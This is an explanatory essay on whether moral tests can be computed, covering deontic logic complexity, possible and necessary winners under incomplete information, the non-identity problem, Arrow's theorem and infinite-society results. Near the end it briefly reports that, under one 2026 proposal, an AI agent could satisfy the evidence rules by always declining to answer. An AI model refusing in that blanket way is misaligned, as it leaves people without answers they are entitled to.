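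The amount of computation also depends on how someone formalises a theory. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), describe two earlier analyses as conflicting. In the first, from 2005, both consequentialism and deontology take exponential time in the worst case. In the second, published by Lindner and two colleagues in 2020, a program can check a plan against act-based duties in time proportional to the size of the case, but the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. Principles about avoiding harm are complete for *co-NP*, the class in which every "no" has a proof that is quick to check. These results need not conflict, because the analyses may have formalised the theories differently. In the flood example, how hard a duty was to check depended on what it mentioned.

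### What "necessarily" and "ought" cost

A program that uses logic to test a maxim often has to check whether a set of statements can all be true together. This check takes more computation the more the logic can express. Stenseke collects results for several logics that a moral test might use.

| What the logic adds | Cost of checking whether statements can hold together |
|---|---|
| Only "and", "or" and "not" | NP-complete |
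| Necessity and possibility, in the common systems K, T and S4 | PSPACE-complete |
| What agents know, including what everyone knows that everyone knows | EXPTIME-complete |
| What must be true after an action or program | EXPTIME-complete |
| Who sees to it that something happens, in one fragment | undecidable |

Standard Deontic Logic treats "ought" as a kind of necessity. It is stronger than K and weaker than S4, and every logic between those two is at least as hard to decide as any problem in PSPACE. A short formula with n nested operators can describe a tree of possible worlds that splits in two at each level, with 2ⁿ worlds at the last. A program needs little memory to examine one branch at a time, but it may have to examine all of them.

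The last row concerns the logic of agency, which distinguishes "the board sees to it that the street stays dry" from "the street stays dry". Moral rules often need this distinction, because the board deserves no credit if the street stayed dry only for lack of rain. But Schwarzentruber and Semmling proved in 2014 that a fragment of this logic, which philosophers use to build logics of obligation, is undecidable. Other fragments are decidable.

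Some logics avoid possible worlds. Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair that links a fact to a duty, but its main decision problems are still NP-hard or co-NP-hard. In 2013, Governatori and colleagues designed a tractable logic that allows exceptions to rules and distinguishes what a rule explicitly permits from what no rule forbids. The tradeoff is that "ought" can apply only to a simple statement or its negation. The logic can ​directly express a duty to shut gate 3, but not a duty to shut either gate 3 or gate 4.

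These results describe the worst case, and many useful formulas are far easier to decide. Stenseke notes that engineers verify software with the logic of actions and programs, even though that logic is EXPTIME-complete. Olson's proof about murdering a rival has only eight lines, so the size of the search is unlikely to be its main difficulty.

### Can anyone owe what nobody can compute?

Consequentialists can reply that a criterion of rightness does not have to be usable, so the setting that does the least damage is the best one even if the board cannot find it.

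Critics can answer that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can find the best setting in time, the board has no duty to choose it, and a theory that imposes this duty is wrong. As part of his *Moral Tractability Thesis*, Stenseke defends the similar view that if a theory is meant to guide action, its followers should face problems that are tractable for them.

The disagreement depends on what "can" means. When we decide what to demand of people, "can" should include being able to find out what to do. The board can physically move every gate to its best position, just as anyone standing at a safe can dial the right combination. If "can" means only this, the duty still holds. But we would not blame a bystander for leaving a safe shut if they had no way to learn the combination, even if medicine inside would have saved a life.

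Even in this sense, an NP-hardness result does not show that the board is unable to do its duty, because NP-hardness, like undecidability, describes a class of cases, not a single case. A board with five gates can try all 32 settings, and a board with sixty may still find the best setting easily if its gates hardly affect each other. Whether inability excuses the board therefore depends on the particular gates, the time and the equipment, and the excuse is a poor one if the board refused to buy a suitable computer when it could have.

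"Ought implies can" therefore limits what we can demand of an agent in a particular case, but it does not refute the criterion. Consequentialists still have to explain what the board should do when it cannot find the best setting. They might tell it to use the best procedure it can finish in time, but finding that procedure may be another hard problem, which brings back the regress of calculating whether to calculate.

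### What shortcuts save

An *approximation algorithm* gives an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best one. For the flood, suppose each street depends on three different gates and the board tosses a coin to set each gate. A street floods only if all three of its gates are in the wrong position, which has a probability of 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the streets stay dry. A program can guarantee at least this fraction, or 700 streets in a town of 800. It sets one gate at a time, always choosing the position that gives the higher average number of dry streets if the remaining gates are set by coin toss.

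In the 1990s the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no fast program can guarantee keeping more than 7/8 of the streets dry, even in towns where some setting would keep them all dry. The prohibition requires finding out whether the board could have prevented the flooding on the other 100 streets, and the fast program cannot determine that. Someone also has to decide whether 7/8 is good enough and whether it matters which streets flood.

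Rules of thumb save work by reusing earlier answers. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions with random values between −40 and +40. Three programs started without these values. The first tried every action, then compared all the values whenever a situation came up again. The second repeated any action with a positive value. The third also tried every action, but stored the best one as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that".

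Over 300 decisions, the second program was much faster than the first but accepted values that were merely good enough. The third reached the same best values as the first with a twentieth of the computation. Much of this saving arose because the first program kept repeating its comparison although nothing had changed. The stored rules still guaranteed the best values only because the same ten situations returned with the same values. If a value had changed, the third program would have kept following its old rule.

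It also had to try every action, including any worth −40, before it could store a rule. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only where no action has a devastating result, which excludes many of the decisions that most need a moral test.

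## What can a test say when parties or interests are missing?

Stenseke and Balkenius's programs could find the values they lacked by trying every action. A town council cannot test every schedule of roadworks on a household to see how much each one disturbs its sleep. It has to decide with incomplete information, and the gaps have different causes. Perhaps nobody knows how much a plan would burden a household. People may know exactly what the stakes are but be unable to rank them. Someone else may have supplied a household's figures without consulting it. Sometimes the decision determines who is affected, or even who will exist.

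### A fourth household

Suppose the council discovers that a fourth household can hear the drills. The engineers have not measured the noise there, so the council knows only that this household would lose between 0 and 6 nights of sleep under each plan.

| Plan | Largest burden on the first three households | Burden on the fourth | Largest burden overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
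| B | 5 | 0 to 6 | 5 or 6 |
| C | 4 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 |

A *completion* is one way of filling in the missing parts of a case. With seven possible figures for each of three plans, there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 completions, and the council's rule settles every one of them. The test can therefore have three verdicts:

- **Admissible:** the plan passes under every completion.
- **Inadmissible:** the plan fails under every completion.
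- **Undetermined:** the plan passes under some completions and fails under others.

Plan A passes if the fourth household would sleep well under every plan. It fails if the household would lose 5 nights under A and none under C, because A's largest burden is then 5 and C's is 4. So A, which passed when the council knew of three households, is now undetermined, as are B and C.

The council can determine that A passes without filling in the whole table. It only has to learn that A's burden on the fourth household is at most 4 nights. A's largest burden is then 3 or 4, while C's is at least 4 and B's is at least 5, so A passes whatever the other figures are. B is then inadmissible, but C remains undetermined because its largest burden could still tie with A's at 4.

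The verdict also depends on the range. If the engineers had said "0 to 4" without good evidence, A would have counted as admissible from the start, and the table would not have shown the risk.

### Possible and necessary winners

Researchers who study voting have worked out the same idea in detail. In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang call a candidate a *necessary winner* if the candidate wins under every way of completing the voters' preferences, and a *possible winner* if the candidate wins under at least one. An admissible plan corresponds to a necessary winner, and an undetermined plan corresponds to a possible winner that is not a necessary one.

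Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* gives an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The first voter has said only that a is the best. The second has said only that b is better than a. The third ranks c first, a second and b last. To win, a candidate must beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Candidate a already beats b by two votes to one. Against c, each has one vote, so the result depends on the second voter. If that voter prefers a to c, then a is a necessary winner, because it wins however the first voter ranks b and c.

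Xia and Conitzer point out in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* that working out when to stop asking voters questions is exactly the necessary-winner problem.

A computer can check 343 completions instantly, but the number grows exponentially with the number of gaps. The council's rule allows a shortcut that replaces the 343 checks with two. The council first fills in the worst figures for A, 6 nights under A and none under B or C. If A passes then, it passes under every completion. The council then fills in the best figures for A, and if A fails then, it fails under every completion.

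Konczak and Lang proposed a similar shortcut for elections in which each place in a voter's ranking earns a fixed number of points. They compared a candidate's highest possible score with each rival's lowest possible score, and concluded that possible winners are easy to find. One case of their own example shows that the method fails. Suppose each voter ranks four candidates, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last.

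- One voter puts Ann first and Dev last, but has not said whether Ben or Cara comes second.
- Two voters rank Cara above Ben and Ben above Ann, but have not said where Dev belongs.

Ben can get at most 2 points from each voter, or 6 in total. Cara can get as few as 5, with 1 from the first voter and 2 from each of the others. Ann's and Dev's lowest scores are smaller still, so Ben counts as a possible winner under the shortcut. But each of the last two voters gives Ben 2 points only by ranking Dev below him, and gives Cara as few as 2 only by ranking Dev first, so the two cannot happen on the same ballot. Cara beats Ben by at least one point on each of those two ballots and trails him by at most one point on the first, so Ben cannot win.

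Xia and Conitzer later proved that finding possible winners under this points rule is NP-complete, even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs of candidates unranked, but finding necessary winners is tractable. Under some other rules, including knockout contests, both problems are hard. With a fixed number of candidates and equally weighted votes, both are tractable whenever the voting rule itself is.

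The council would make the same mistake as Konczak and Lang if it used its shortcut when the unknown figures are linked. Suppose the fourth household lives beside the yard where the crew starts its machines, so it loses the same number of nights under every plan. Then A passes in all seven remaining completions. If the number is 6, for example, the largest burden is 6 under every plan and A ties with the others. But the shortcut would return "undetermined", because it would compare 6 nights under A with none under B and C, a combination that is no longer possible. For this reason, *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (2010) considers only *consistent* completions of people's preferences.

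### When more facts would not help

A voter may have a complete ranking that the organisers don't know yet, or may refuse to compare two candidates. Konczak and Lang call these "epistemic" and "intrinsic" incompleteness, and think completions suit the epistemic kind better.

In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar distinction in moral reasoning. He calls a ranking *tentatively* incomplete if more information or thought might complete it. He calls it *assertively* incomplete if the reasoning is finished and its conclusion is that neither option is at least as good as the other.

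In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one attack. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as carefully as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two losses or call them equally bad. If so, "undetermined" would be the wrong verdict, because it suggests that some further fact would settle the matter.

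The wording of the test now matters. A test might require an option to be at least as good as every alternative, which Sen calls *optimal*. Or it might require only that no alternative be better, which he calls *maximal*. If every pair of options can be ranked, both tests pass the same options. In Ashraf's case, neither rescue is optimal but both are maximal, so the first test forbids both and the second permits both.

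Sen recommends the second test, and he seems right, because the first would leave Ashraf with no permissible choice. The second test still rules out some options. If Ashraf could also stand by and let both attacks happen, doing so would be worse than either rescue, so it would not be maximal.

A programmer may exclude this possibility without noticing. Kim and colleagues' utility principle assigns every action a number, its total expected utility. Any two numbers can be ranked, so a program that applies the principle cannot represent Ashraf's conclusion.

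The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options such as these may be comparable. Suppose the terrorists threatened 1,001 people instead of 1,000. If the two original losses had been equal, the extra life should make it clear that Ashraf must save the people. If the choice remains just as hard, the losses were not equal. Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. This would change the explanation of Ashraf's difficulty, but not the result of a test for maximal options, because when two options are on a par, neither is better than the other.

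The American philosopher Isaac Levi also developed an account of choice without a complete ranking. Helzner explains in *Admissibility in a Logical Framework* that Levi represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and that unresolved conflicts between values raise similar problems. By Levi's basic requirement, an option is "admissible" if it is the best available under at least one probability in the set. Admissible options are rational to choose but need not be morally allowed. They resemble possible winners, with each probability serving as a completion.

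Under this approach, a program may have to reconsider an option it has rejected if another option becomes unavailable. Suppose a water board can install one pump before a flood that will come from either the east or the west. A pump in the east would save 10 houses from an eastern flood and none from a western one, and a pump in the west would do the reverse. A pump in the middle would save 4 houses either way. The board knows only that the chance of an eastern flood is between 30% and 70%. The middle is never the best of the three sites, because whatever the chance is within that range, one of the other sites saves at least 5 houses on average. But if the western site is unavailable, the middle becomes admissible, because at a 30% chance of an eastern flood the eastern pump would save only 3 houses on average.

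No single ranking of the sites can reproduce these verdicts. The eastern and middle sites are both admissible when they are the only two options, so a ranking would have to rank them equally. The middle site would then be admissible whenever the eastern site was, but adding the western site rules out only the middle one. A program that follows Levi therefore has to go back to the probabilities whenever the list of options changes, rather than reuse one ranking.

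### Present in the table but unheard

Habermas's discourse ethics requires everyone affected to take part in the discussion, but this may not ensure that all their interests are considered. Jaggar and Tobin (2013), in *Situating Moral Justification*, argue that people can be included in a discussion and still go unheard.

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak discusses Indian widows who burned to death on their husbands' funeral pyres. British colonisers described these women as victims and Indian men described them as heroes, but the women's own view was missing. A table of interests could still have a complete row for each widow, so a program that searched for missing data would find none.

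Asking people directly may not be enough either. The philosopher Uma Narayan writes that many girls of her grandmother's generation thought they were personally unfortunate and did not see social arrangements as the cause. A survey could record their answers accurately and still contain no complaint about those arrangements. Jaggar and Tobin think people in this position need to work out a vocabulary with others who share their experience before they can join an open debate.

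Imagination is not a reliable substitute for the missing parties. Jaggar and Tobin quote the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who calls it hubris to assume that we can imagine what a Holocaust survivor went through. They also cite Iris Young's warning that privileged people who imagine themselves in someone else's position tend to rely on fantasies. Gensler's golden rule relies on the same kind of imagination, so it has this problem too.

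The column headings can also leave something out. Westerners usually define poverty by material resources, but Jaggar and Tobin report that some Indigenous Australians consider themselves poor if they lack relationships with kin. A development plan that raised everyone's income but scattered families across the country would do very well in a table with a column for money and none for kinship.

The three-way verdict does not protect against this error, because completions change the figures in the table but not its rows and columns. "Admissible under every completion" therefore covers only the rows and columns that somebody thought to include. Jaggar and Tobin argue that powerful people have disproportionate influence over who counts as having interests at stake.

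These examples are a strong objection to treating a recorded agreement as proof that a norm is valid, but a weaker one to Habermas's ideal itself. He accepts that real discussions only approximate it, and Jaggar and Tobin concede that it could allow temporarily closed groups. Jaggar and Tobin's own conditions for good moral reasoning would be no easier to program. The people in a dispute must find the reasoning plausible and be able to take part in it and act on it, and it must not abuse anyone's power or vulnerability. Jaggar and Tobin say that nobody can apply these conditions mechanically.

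The council could at least mark which figures came from the household they describe. If a landlord reports that his tenant would lose 2 nights, the council could enter "0 to 6" until the tenant replies. This would leave more verdicts undetermined, but the table would reflect what the council knows.

### When the decision determines the parties

Sometimes nobody can list the affected parties before the decision, because who is affected depends on the result. Suppose a town votes on whether to divert traffic through a neighbouring village. In the town, 160 people are in favour and 140 are against. All 50 villagers are against.

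If only the town votes, the diversion wins by 160 to 140 and affects the villagers, so they should have had a vote. But if the villagers also vote, the diversion loses by 190 to 160, and they are not affected. Neither list of voters matches the people the resulting decision affects.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin discussed this kind of circle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a principle of including everyone affected has to cover everyone the decision *might* affect. This removes the circle, because the list now depends on the options, not on which one wins. The villagers get a vote because the diversion is on the agenda. But Goodin recognised that the list could then include almost everyone in the world.

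Derek Parfit described a more difficult problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community can use up its resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the later people have lives worth living, using up the resources makes none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

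The table below gives each group an invented score for hardship.

| Future people | If the community uses up resources | If it conserves them |
|---|---|---|
| Those born only if it uses them up | 5 | do not exist |
| Those born only if it conserves them | do not exist | 3 |

More data cannot fill in the entries marked "do not exist." A rule that compares the largest hardship in each column rejects using up the resources, because 5 is greater than 3. Under a rule that counts a hardship only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, nobody has a complaint against either policy. Choosing between these rules is a moral question that more information about the future people would not answer.

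If a programmer carelessly stored "do not exist" as 0, everyone in the table would have a complaint about being born under the second rule, since any hardship is greater than 0. A test that allowed no complaints would then forbid anyone to have a child.

### When a blank counts as "nobody"

A traveller who finds no 3.10 train in a timetable can conclude that no such train exists, because the railway company is supposed to list them all. This is the closed-world assumption, and it's reasonable when someone has made sure the list is complete. The council has no such assurance. A program that reads the fourth household's blank cells as 0 approves A and rejects B and C, as if the household did not exist.

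A test can also permit a murder when a party or interest is missing. Olson's proof that Karli may not murder Jan, the other job candidate, depends on premise B2, that someone else wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so by premise B1 her plan fails.

Olson does not consider what happens if no rival is on record, so that B2 is missing and everything else stays the same. Under the rules, it then no longer follows that anyone murders Karli, so the proof cannot show that her plan fails and never reaches a contradiction.

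This shows only that Olson's proof fails, and some other proof might still reach a contradiction. A situation that contains only Karli and Jan rules that out. Karli murders Jan, gets the job by doing so and keeps it. She wills exactly what is true in this situation, and Jan wills nothing. Nobody murders Karli, so B1 holds. Only Karli wills to be hired over someone, and she murders that person, so the universal law holds too. Olson's rules for willing and causing also hold. No contradiction therefore follows from B1 and the rules, and the definition makes the murder permissible.

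Olson's default forbids any maxim that nobody can prove permissible. It does not help when a premise is missing, because the definition already makes Karli's maxim permissible without that premise.

If a program checked completions instead, it would classify the murder as impermissible in those with a rival and permissible in those without one, and return "undetermined". That is better than permitting the murder, but it is still an odd verdict. The program would return it because, under the practical reading, the murder is impermissible only if universal murder would defeat Karli's purpose.

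Olson gives Karli's uncertainty about rivals as one reason for including B2. A much better reason, which Olson also gives, is that Karli can be quite certain that Jan wants to be hired over her. Jan is the other candidate, so a program could derive B2 from the description of the case if it had a rule that candidates want to be hired over each other. Karli's uncertainty supports only the claim that there *may* be a rival. To conclude that there *is* one, we would need a policy of assuming whatever counts against her plan when the facts are uncertain, and that policy is not a fact about her situation.

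### A list that may never end

Even with full information about each party, a test may be undecidable if the parties can only be listed one after another. The proof adapts the method Englert and colleagues used for the railway switch, which relies on the halting problem. It does not come from Olson or the literature on voting.

For any program P, we can define a plan that affects an endless list of future residents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Resident n loses 6 nights if P finishes at exactly step n, and none otherwise. Suppose that losing more than 4 nights is an excessive burden.

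1. Anyone can find the burden on a particular resident by running P for n steps.
2. If P finishes, it does so at some step n, and resident n has an excessive burden.
3. If P never finishes, nobody has an excessive burden.
4. So "no one is excessively burdened" is true if and only if P never finishes. A procedure that decided this for every such plan would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

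Someone who checks the residents in order will eventually find an excessive burden if there is one. "Someone is excessively burdened" is therefore semi-decidable, but "no one is excessively burdened" is not.

P's instructions fix every resident's burden, so these verdicts are determined and no information is missing, but no method finds the verdict for every P. The council has the opposite problem with its fourth household. Its method works on any complete table, but the council lacks the figures to complete this one.

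The proof also works without infinitely many people, who cause further problems for theories that rank outcomes. Suppose a registry first lists one resident with no burden. It then runs the program P and, if P finishes, adds a second resident who loses 6 nights. The list never has more than two names, but no procedure can decide for every P whether the second name will appear. This is because nobody announces that the list is complete.

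Goodin's list of everyone a decision might affect could easily have no clear end. Institutions deal with this by closing the list. A court may refuse new claims after a certain date, and the council could count only the households on its register on 1 March. The test then becomes decidable, but anyone who arrives later has no say.

### Choosing a default

A programmer also has to specify what happens after a program returns "undetermined". The table applies four possible defaults to the roadworks.

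| Default | What the council does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | rejects all three plans | people who use the damaged road |
| Allow | may choose any plan, even B | probably the fourth household |
| Ask | questions the fourth household | whoever has to ask and answer |
| Defer | waits for better figures | people who need the repair soon |

Leaving the road damaged is also a plan with its own burdens, so forbidding may be less cautious than it looks. If the council adds this plan to the table, it may also be undetermined, and the default would then forbid everything.

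Allowing treats the three plans alike, although A passes in 260 of the 343 completions, C in 120 and B in only 25. Lang describes this kind of counting as a way to tell candidates apart when almost all are possible winners. The counts are not probabilities unless every completion is equally likely, which the council has no reason to assume. But they show how much information the council would ignore by treating B like A.

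Asking can take little effort if someone chooses the question well. The council only needs to ask whether the household would lose more than 4 nights under A, and a "no" settles A. Lu and Boutilier (2020) argue that demanding complete rankings may place an unjustified burden on people when little is at stake, as in scheduling a meeting. Lang describes a method that asks voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on, and stops as soon as there is a necessary winner. In practice, it saves a lot of communication.

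But the household may have a reason to lie. If it dislikes A, it can claim that it would lose 6 nights under A and none under C. Lang notes that a candidate is a necessary winner exactly when the missing voters could not prevent the win however they voted. Similarly, once a plan is admissible under every completion, no answer within the range can change the verdict, so the council need not worry about lies. Asking doesn't help if the parties don't exist yet, and it wouldn't help Ashraf, who already knows everything relevant.

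Deferring makes sense when the missing information is expected to arrive. Suppose 3 people have not yet replied to a poll to choose a meeting date. Tuesday has 9 votes, Wednesday has 5, and no other date has more than 5. By Lang's formula, the organiser can stop waiting, because Tuesday's lead of 4 is at least as large as the number of missing votes. This only works if the organiser knows how many people will vote. Otherwise, Lang suggests looking for a candidate that is likely enough to win.

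People may have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability." He later illustrated the harm of waiting with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. Sen points out that eating either would have been better than starving.

If the council has to choose tonight, it could pick the plan with the smallest maximum *regret*, which is the most by which a plan's largest burden could exceed that of the best alternative. A's maximum regret is 2, because its largest burden could be 6 when C's is 4. B and C each have a maximum regret of 3, because their largest burdens could each be 6 when A's is 3. The council would choose A. Lang includes this method among the fallbacks for voting, but warns that it can select a candidate who is not a possible winner.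 Choosing A this way does not make it admissible, so the council should still record the verdict as undetermined.

*Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes rules for judging whether an AI agent has enough evidence for the kind of statement it makes. Under these rules, "underdetermined" is a valid result, not an error. The rules cover statements, not the morality of actions. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft that expired in July 2026.

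Romanchuk also states the defaults openly. Unclear statements count as firm claims, so that agents cannot avoid the rules by being vague. An agent may always say that it cannot determine the answer, so it could satisfy the rules by never answering anything. Romanchuk acknowledges that too many refusals may be undesirable, but leaves that problem to whoever builds the application.

The best default depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it. If the council wrongly allows A, the fourth household may lose six nights of sleep, and the council could pay for a hotel. If a program wrongly allows Karli's plan, Jan dies, whereas if it forbids the plan, Karli loses only a job she would have got by murder.

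## Can everyone's conflicting interests be ranked by a computable rule?

The council could not finish its table because it lacked figures for the fourth household. A test can also fail when everyone has stated their interests in full, because someone still has to combine conflicting interests into one ranking.

### A majority cycle

Suppose three neighbours share a plot of land, which they could turn into a playground, allotments or a car park.

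| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | playground | allotments | car park |
| Noah | allotments | car park | playground |
| Olga | car park | playground | allotments |

Mia and Olga prefer the playground to the allotments, so it wins that vote two to one. Mia and Noah prefer the allotments to the car park. But Noah and Olga prefer the car park to the playground, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, although each neighbour's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this in 1785.

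If a use of the land is admissible only when no majority prefers another, none of the three uses is admissible. Sen's advice to accept any option that no alternative beats does not help, because each use loses to another.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and others studied the faults of particular voting methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the American economist Kenneth Arrow broke new ground by listing conditions that a good method should meet and asking which methods meet them. His conditions apply to any rule that turns people's rankings into one overall ranking:

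- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the result ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
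- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The *Borda count*, which gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, never produces a cycle but violates independence. Suppose three of five people rank the playground first, the allotments second and the car park last. The other two rank the allotments first, the car park second and the playground last. The allotments win with 7 points to the playground's 6. If those two people move the car park to last place, the playground wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the playground against the allotments.

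The proof of Arrow's theorem concerns *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking also places that option higher. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) gives a detailed version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a group gets its way on x over y when everyone outside it disagrees. Let its members rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The result ranks x above y because the group gets its way, and y above z by unanimity. It therefore ranks x above z, however the others rank those two. By independence, the group always gets its way on x over z. Similar arrangements cover every other pair, so the group is decisive.
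2. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Give one part the ranking x, y, z, the other part y, z, x, and everyone outside the group z, x, y. These are the neighbours' three rankings.
3. The whole group prefers y to z, so the result ranks y above z.
4. If the result also ranks y above x, the part with the ranking y, z, x has got its way against everyone else. By step 1, that part is decisive.
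5. Otherwise the result ranks x at least as high as y, and so above z. Only the part with the ranking x, y, z wanted that, so that part is decisive.
6. Every decisive group of two or more people therefore contains a smaller one. With finitely many people, the splitting ends at one person, who is a dictator.

This argument does not depend on any limit to computation. Three people can each rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, which makes 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Any rule for them can be written as a table with 2,197 rows, and a program only has to look up the right row. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, points out that every rule for a fixed, finite set of people and options is computable in this way. Arrow's theorem implies that no such table meets all the conditions.

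### What it costs to escape

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. Mia's ranking does not show whether she slightly prefers the playground or desperately needs it. Arrow left this information out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen extended the framework to include measures of welfare and comparisons between people.

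The council's rule for the roadworks shows how much such comparisons help. It ranks plans by their largest burden on any household, so it always produces a ranking. If every household loses less sleep under one plan than under another, the rule ranks that plan higher. Its ranking of two plans depends only on the burdens under those two, and no household is a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the rule because it uses more than rankings, but it has to assume that a broken night counts the same in every house. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that minimises the total number of broken nights either, for the same reason, so the council still has to choose between the two rules.

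If people's welfare cannot be compared, the neighbours have to give up one of the five conditions. Each row of the table describes a rule that meets the other four.

| Condition given up | Example of a rule | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Borda count | a third option can decide between two others |
| Social ordering | rank x above y only if everyone prefers x | no verdict when two people disagree |
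| Unrestricted domain | majority vote among an odd number of people, on options along a line | no guarantee for other preferences |
| Unanimity | always use the same fixed ranking | everyone's preferences are irrelevant |
| No dictator | copy Mia's ranking | Noah's and Olga's preferences are irrelevant |

The third row covers choices such as the size of a budget. Majorities never cycle if each person likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Where it applies, this is probably the solution that gives up the least, but the neighbours' three uses for the plot do not lie along a line. For them, the Borda count seems the most reasonable of the five, although it gives people a reason to misreport how they rank an option that has no chance of winning.

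### Infinitely many people

The last step of the proof assumes a finite number of people. In 1970, the American mathematician Peter Fishburn showed that the theorem fails without this assumption. If there are infinitely many people, a finite number of options (at least three), and no restriction on how people rank them, some rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. Every decisive group of more than one person still contains a smaller decisive group, but the splitting may never reach a single person.

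Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann later described the decisive groups under any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions. Any group that contains a decisive group is also decisive, and so is the overlap of any two decisive groups. For every group, either the group or its complement (everyone outside it) is decisive, but not both. Mathematicians call such a collection an *ultrafilter*. If there is no dictator, no finite group is decisive, so every group that leaves out only finitely many people is decisive.

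Suppose society consists of everyone alive now and an endless series of future people. Under the simplest of these rules, the result stays the same if finitely many people change their minds, so the preferences of people alive now make no difference. The absence of a dictator also doesn't ensure equal treatment. If we number the people, either the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones are decisive, so the result can change if each even-numbered person swaps preferences with an odd-numbered neighbour. Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, proves that such inequality persists in infinite societies under a modest assumption about the range of possible preferences.

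Fishburn's proof also doesn't show how to find the rule. It relies on the *axiom of choice*, the assumption that there is a way to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if nobody can state a method for picking. Eastaugh explains that the other usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove Fishburn's theorem.

Mihara asked whether a program could run one of these rules. He wanted rules to be computable so that they would give the same result whoever applied them, with no room for the authority's personal judgement. His theorem makes the following assumptions:

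- There are at least three options, and the people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end.
- For any two options x and y, some program can determine whether any given person prefers x to y. The rule has to work for every combination of rankings that satisfies this.
- The input for a pair of options is a set of programs that identify who prefers x, who prefers y and who is indifferent.
- The rule meets unanimity and independence, and always produces a ranking.

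The rule is *pairwise computable* if, for each pair of options x and y, some program can always compute from this input whether the result ranks x above y. The program may differ from pair to pair. Mihara proved that every pairwise computable rule that satisfies the assumptions has a dictator.

The proof uses the halting problem, much like the earlier argument about the endless list of residents. Suppose a rule has no dictator and is pairwise computable. For any program P, let person n prefer x to y if P finishes within n steps, and y to x otherwise. Running P for n steps shows what person n prefers. If P finishes, all but finitely many people prefer x, so the rule ranks x above y. If P never finishes, everyone prefers y, so the rule ranks y above x. Computing the ranking would therefore determine whether P finishes, which no program can do for every P.

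Mihara later gave a concrete example of a rule without a dictator for this kind of society, but a program could run such a rule only by consulting an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

Mihara also applies the theorem about infinite societies to a finite group that faces infinitely many possible states of the world, which makes it relevant to real decisions. For example, a government agency asks experts whether a new medicine should be available by prescription or only for experiments on animals. Their answers depend on facts that nobody will know in time, such as the benefits of another dozen years of research. Mihara counts each expert in each possible state as a separate "individual". A dictator would then be one expert in one possible state, and that expert's opinion about that state would be a poor basis for a policy. The agency can avoid the theorem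 by grouping the states into a finite list, though this ignores some differences between them.

### An endless series of generations

Comparing people's welfare lets a finite group escape Arrow's theorem, but it is not enough for an endless series of generations. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, represents each generation's welfare by a number from 0 to 1, and a possible future by an endless list of these numbers. He looks for a ranking of all such lists with these properties:

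- **Complete and transitive:** of any two lists, one is better or they are equally good, and there are no cycles.
- **Equal treatment:** rearranging the welfare of finitely many generations leaves a list equally good.
- **Pareto:** if every generation is better off in one list than in another, the first list is better.

The Swedish economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. He started with a partial ranking, in which one list beats another if we can rearrange finitely many of its entries so that no generation is worse off and at least one is better off. This leaves most pairs of lists unranked. Svensson then used a theorem that any partial ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice.

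Zame showed that proving such a ranking exists requires the axiom of choice. Its existence can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory plus a weaker choice axiom that he says is enough for almost all of formal economics. He also showed that no explicitly defined ranking can be proved from the usual axioms to have all three properties, even with the full axiom of choice.

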